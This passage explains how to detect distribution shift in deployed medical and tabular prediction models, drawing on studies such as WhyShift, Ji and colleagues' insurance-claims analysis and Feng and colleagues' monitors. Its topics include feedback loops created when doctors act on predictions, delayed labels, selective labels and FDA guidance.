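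An analyst who knows which inputs are causes can monitor the chance of disease given the causes, which changes in an epidemic. The analyst can separately monitor the distribution of the effects given the disease and the causes, which changes when a variant produces new symptoms. An analyst who doesn't know which inputs are causes can use DetectShift, a method from *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) that tests separately for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X). Changes in P(Y) and P(Y|X) without a detected change in P(X|Y) suggest label shift, although the sample may be too small to reveal a change in P(X|Y).

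Under pure label shift, every patient's odds change by the same factor, so a risk model still ranks patients correctly and needs only a new baseline. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* reports on a registry of intensive-care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, in which 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed between eras. These changes partly cancelled out, and the study's risk model still separated high-risk patients from low-risk ones on later data. Its main fault was that it predicted too many deaths in the final fifth of the period. This fits label shift, but better care that reduced every patient's odds of death by the same factor would have produced the same pattern.

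### Causes that the record leaves out

Suppose a model predicts hospital admission from age and symptoms, but the record doesn't include how severe the symptoms are. Among patients with the same record, 20% are severe cases and 80% are mild. If 60% of severe cases and 5% of mild cases need admission, the admission rate for this record is 16%. Then a pandemic starts, many mild cases stay at home, and severe cases make up half of the patients with this record. The admission rate rises to 32.5%, although severe and mild cases are each as likely to need admission as before.

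The monitor registers this as a mechanism shift, but it would have been an input shift if the record had included severity. Unrecorded severity plays the same role here as the hidden cause in the linear regression example. In the Duke emergency admissions that Huang and colleagues studied, the missing variable may have been flu.

*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) found signs of this problem in the records of over 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In 2020, insurance claims for diabetes fell while prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug, rose. The same happened with high blood pressure and one of its drugs. Ji and colleagues infer that just as many people had these conditions, but fewer saw a doctor about them. A record without a recent diabetes claim was therefore weaker evidence than before that the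 patient did not have diabetes.

The definition of the label can also change. Between 2017 and 2018, laboratories in the same data switched to a different formula for estimating kidney function and recorded results under a different code. A model trained to predict a low result under the old code could correctly identify a patient with poor kidney function and still have its prediction scored as wrong. Ji and colleagues solved this by merging six codes into one outcome. The 2017 and 2018 models then performed equally well on the 2018 data.

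The most direct way to deal with a missing cause is to record it. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict from census data whether Californians earned over $50,000. Its accuracy was 10.3 points lower in Puerto Rico. The gap was largest among educated people in fields such as business and teaching, which suggested that language mattered. Adding each person's English proficiency to the inputs reduced the drop to 2.1 points. The same variable made no significant difference for South Dakota, so an analyst needs some idea of what differs between the two datasets to choose which variable to add.

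Hospitals can also watch for changes in how they collect data. *Validation is not enough* separates changes in the patient population from changes in workflow, and looks for workflow changes in the share of missing inputs, delays in the data and which features are available. A jump in missing values on the day of an alarm would suggest that the alarm came from a change in record-keeping rather than a change in the patients.

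### How often real shifts change the mechanism

To measure how common mechanism shifts are, Liu and colleagues built WhyShift, a benchmark of five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained models on data from one state, city or year, tested them on data from another, and used Cai and colleagues' method to split each loss of accuracy into the parts due to input shifts and mechanism shifts. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 comparisons. Mechanism shifts accounted for most of the loss in 80% of these according to the paper's introduction, but 87% according to a later section.

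They also selected examples to show a range of shifts:

| Prediction | Old and new data | Loss of accuracy, in points | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Length of taxi ride | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severity of accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
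| Public health insurance | New York in 2010, New York in 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Only the last row compares a place with its own past, as a monitor does, and in that row the change in inputs caused most of the loss. Liu and colleagues found prominent natural input shifts only in comparisons over time. Their headline figure is therefore good evidence that a model may fail when it moves to a new place. It is weak evidence about how often a mechanism shift will occur in one monitored place, and none of the data are medical.

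*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) studies 7,650 shifts and also describes mechanism shifts as prevalent in tabular data, because of missing variables and hidden causes. But these shifts are also all between places, and they come from three of the same census datasets. The percentages in the table also call for caution because they describe the mechanism only on inputs that both datasets share. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a shift in P(Y|X) is not well defined when the old and new data contain different kinds of input.

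Ji and colleagues have the most extensive evidence on change over time in medicine. They tested 242 health outcomes in successive years from 2015 to 2020, which gave 1,010 prediction tasks. For each task, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, and counted a shift if the newer model did significantly better on the current year's data. They found shifts in 98 tasks (9.7%), 62 of them in 2020.

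This definition avoids the common mistake of judging a model only by the change in its score. A score can fall because the new year's cases are harder to predict, in which case a new model would do no better. It can also rise while the model becomes outdated. In 2020, for example, the share of patients having a colonoscopy fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. The 2019 model scored better in 2020 than it had in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data scored better still. Comparing each model's score with its score the year before missed 61 of the 98 shifts.

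Not all of the 98 are mechanism shifts, because a new model can also do better after an input shift if the old one had learned little about the new inputs. But some clearly are. For example, after Medicare stopped paying for inpatient consultations, the share of heart-failure patients who had one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%.

Ji and colleagues searched for affected subgroups and found them in 93% of tasks. This figure is hard to interpret because their search could use the outcome itself to define a subgroup. Any two models trained on different samples disagree about some patients, and selecting the patients whose outcomes the newer model predicted better can make that model look like an improvement even if nothing has changed.

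Newer medical studies do not settle whether drift comes from changes in P(X) or in P(Y|X). *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial drift over six years and 455,496 visits to an Australian hospital. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* looks for the causes of drift at the US Veterans Health Administration by measuring changes in the inputs and in the frequency of the outcome. But a change in either P(X) or P(Y|X) can make the outcome more frequent, so these measurements cannot separate the two.

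Small changes in P(Y|X) are probably common in medical data. If so, a sensitive monitor that tests for any change will eventually raise an alarm almost everywhere, so a hospital would do better to test for changes large enough to matter.

### When predictions change outcomes

Suppose a model correctly predicts that certain surgical patients have a 60% risk of nausea if untreated, and a preventive drug halves that risk. When doctors give the drug to 10% of these patients, 57% of the group feel sick. Once doctors trust the model and treat 90% of them, only 33% do. The model now seems to overestimate the risk, although the patients and the drug are the same. If the hospital retrained the model on these outcomes, the model would predict a lower risk, and doctors might stop treating these patients.

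The model predicts what would happen without the drug, a potential outcome that statisticians write as Y(0). They write the outcome with treatment as Y(1). Nobody can observe Y(0) for a treated patient, so one option is to monitor only untreated patients. However, as trust in the model grows, fewer high-risk patients remain untreated, and this alone can change the untreated group's overall error rate.

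Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that untreated patients are enough if the monitor compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two assumptions holds:

- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. Untreated patients at each risk level are then representative, and the treatment rate can change freely.
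- **Time-constant selection bias.** Doctors may use information that isn't in the record, so that untreated patients are healthier than others with the same prediction, but the size of this difference must stay the same.

The second assumption works because a constant difference cancels out when the monitor measures change over time. Suppose patients with a certain prediction have a 40% risk without treatment, but the ones doctors leave untreated have a 30% risk. If the risk without treatment rises to 55% for the whole group, the untreated patients' risk rises to 45%, and the monitor measures the full 15-point change. But if doctors also start to rely more on their own judgement and the difference grows from 10 points to 20, the untreated patients' risk rises only 5 points, to 35%. In a simulation of this kind, the chance of detecting the change fell by 30% in the worst case.

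The monitor is a version of CUSUM that adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions. It sets its threshold by repeatedly simulating outcomes for the patients who arrived, using the relation estimated so far, so the threshold adapts to changes in who goes untreated. The false-alarm rate was too high when the initial sample was small, but approached its target as the sample grew.

A change can be hard to detect when doctors trust a model's predictions too much. In one set of simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, leaving few high-risk patients untreated. This delayed detection substantially when the largest changes were among high-risk patients, but made little difference when low-risk patients changed just as much.

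### The nausea case study

Feng and colleagues applied the monitor to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and began monitoring in mid-December 2019 with a 20% chance of a false alarm. They counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs and assumed conditional exchangeability given the predicted risk.

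The alarm sounded in late 2020, and the chart suggested the change had begun in May. Feng and colleagues list three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health. The alarm does not distinguish between these. The change in anti-nausea drugs could also have affected the care of "untreated" patients, since that group included people who had one drug.

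They then retrained the model after every ten observations, using 40% of the patients for retraining and the rest for monitoring. This monitor raised no alarm, but it started only in October 2020, months after the suspected change.

The study used old records, and doctors had not seen the model's predictions. It shows that the monitor can run on real hospital data, but it doesn't test whether the method still works when doctors act on those predictions.

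### What to monitor when doctors act on a model

The same group compared several monitoring targets in Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment. They consider three criteria:

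1. On average, the model's "will return" and "won't return" predictions must each be right often enough.
2. The same must be true within each of several named subgroups.
3. The predicted risk must not be more extreme than the true risk, beyond a chosen tolerance, for any kind of patient.

For each criterion, the hospital can either assign follow-up appointments at random, with known probabilities, or let doctors decide.

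| Criterion | Assumptions if appointments are random | Assumptions if doctors decide |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of predictions | Positivity | Positivity and conditional exchangeability |
| Accuracy within subgroups | Positivity | Positivity and conditional exchangeability |
| No overconfident predictions | None | Conditional exchangeability |

Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. The first two criteria need it because they average over all patients. If high-risk patients have only a 10% chance of going without a follow-up, each one who goes without must count ten times to represent the others. If they are certain to get a follow-up, there is no one to represent them. This problem becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate and doctors follow it more closely. If doctors decide who gets a follow-up, the hospital must also spend time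 after deployment learning how they decide before it can start monitoring.

The third criterion needs no weights for the same reason that a bet on P(y|x) can ignore the mix of inputs. If the prediction is right for every kind of patient, it is right for any mix of them. However, an alarm may mean only that the model was overconfident about some small group from the start.

Feng and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of change, which differed in the treatment and patients they affected and in whether those patients' risk rose by 10% or 20%. They set each monitor to have a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. Among the methods that accounted for doctors' decisions, the third criterion consistently had the most power, especially when the change was small or affected few patients.

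A simple monitor that ignored doctors' decisions detected the change fastest when it affected everyone, partly because deploying the model had already lowered the model's apparent accuracy. In other cases, the monitor was among the slowest.

Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, whom doctors assigned less often, and slowed it when the change affected other patients. Feng and colleagues conclude that using the third criterion with doctors' own decisions is reasonable here, though the model may first need recalibrating. All 12 simulations assumed that the record contained everything relevant that doctors considered, which is the hardest condition to meet in a real hospital.

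### Labels that arrive late

Before labels arrive, the operator has only the inputs, which cannot reveal a change that affects only the label mechanism. For example, a new home-care programme could make old patients the least likely to return instead of the most likely, without changing the inputs the monitor receives.

Waiting for labels delays every alarm about the label mechanism by at least the length of the wait, as Oda's experiments with late labels showed. Using labels as they arrive can be worse. Suppose 10% of patients return within 30 days of leaving hospital, spread evenly over that time. Ten days after a group leaves, about 3.3% have returned, and nobody has yet completed 30 days without returning. If the monitor uses only the available labels, the return rate appears to be 100%. If it counts missing labels as "did not return", the rate appears to have fallen by two thirds.

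The hospital can avoid both errors by waiting until each patient's 30 days are over. For an earlier warning, it can track returns within ten days as a separate outcome and compare each group's ten-day returns with those of earlier groups. The ten-day measure would miss a change that affects only later returns.

### Labels selected by the model's own decisions

Some cases never get a label. A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and doctors may biopsy only patients whose scans look suspicious. Medical statisticians have studied the second problem, called verification bias, since at least the 1980s.

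Let S be 1 if a case receives a label. A monitor can estimate only P(Y | X, S = 1). This equals P(Y | X) if S is independent of Y given the recorded inputs X, as when a lender approves everyone whose recorded score is above a cutoff. The lender can then raise the cutoff without causing a false alarm in a monitor that compares applicants with the same inputs, though the overall default rate on its loans will fall.

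The test fails when selection depends on something unrecorded. Suppose that among applicants with the same record, half have secure jobs and a 5% default rate, and half have insecure jobs and a 25% default rate. While the lender approves all of them, 15% default. Then loan officers start asking about jobs and approve only the secure half. The default rate falls to 5%, and the monitor reports a mechanism shift even though no applicant's risk has changed.

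A real change can also be hidden. If a recession doubles both default rates at the same time, 10% of the approved borrowers default. The monitored rate falls from 15% to 10%, while the true rate among all applicants with this record rises to 30%.

Recording the applicants' job security would solve this problem, but it would not provide labels for applicants the lender always refuses. If their risk changes, monitoring repayments cannot detect it. The most reliable remedy is to select a few cases at random, regardless of what the model recommends. A lender could approve one in 50 of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept some losses to learn whether they repay.

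In medicine, withholding treatment at random may be unethical. Feng and colleagues mention a milder option, which is to hide the model's recommendation from the doctors of some randomly chosen patients, where this is ethical. A hospital could also order a confirmatory test for a random sample of patients whose first result was negative, if the test is safe.

### What regulators have asked for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Health Canada included monitoring of deployed models in their 2021 principles for good machine learning practice. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance encouraging manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices to plan how they will monitor performance after release. In September 2025, it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of such devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift. The request did not set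 new requirements.

FDA scientists also co-authored both of Feng and colleagues' studies, though the papers do not represent the agency's official views. In the later study, the researchers recommend that hospitals compare monitoring methods in simulations before choosing one, and tell users how it is expected to perform. For a readmission model, that would include how long the monitoring method takes to detect a 10% rise in risk if doctors follow nearly all of the model's recommendations.
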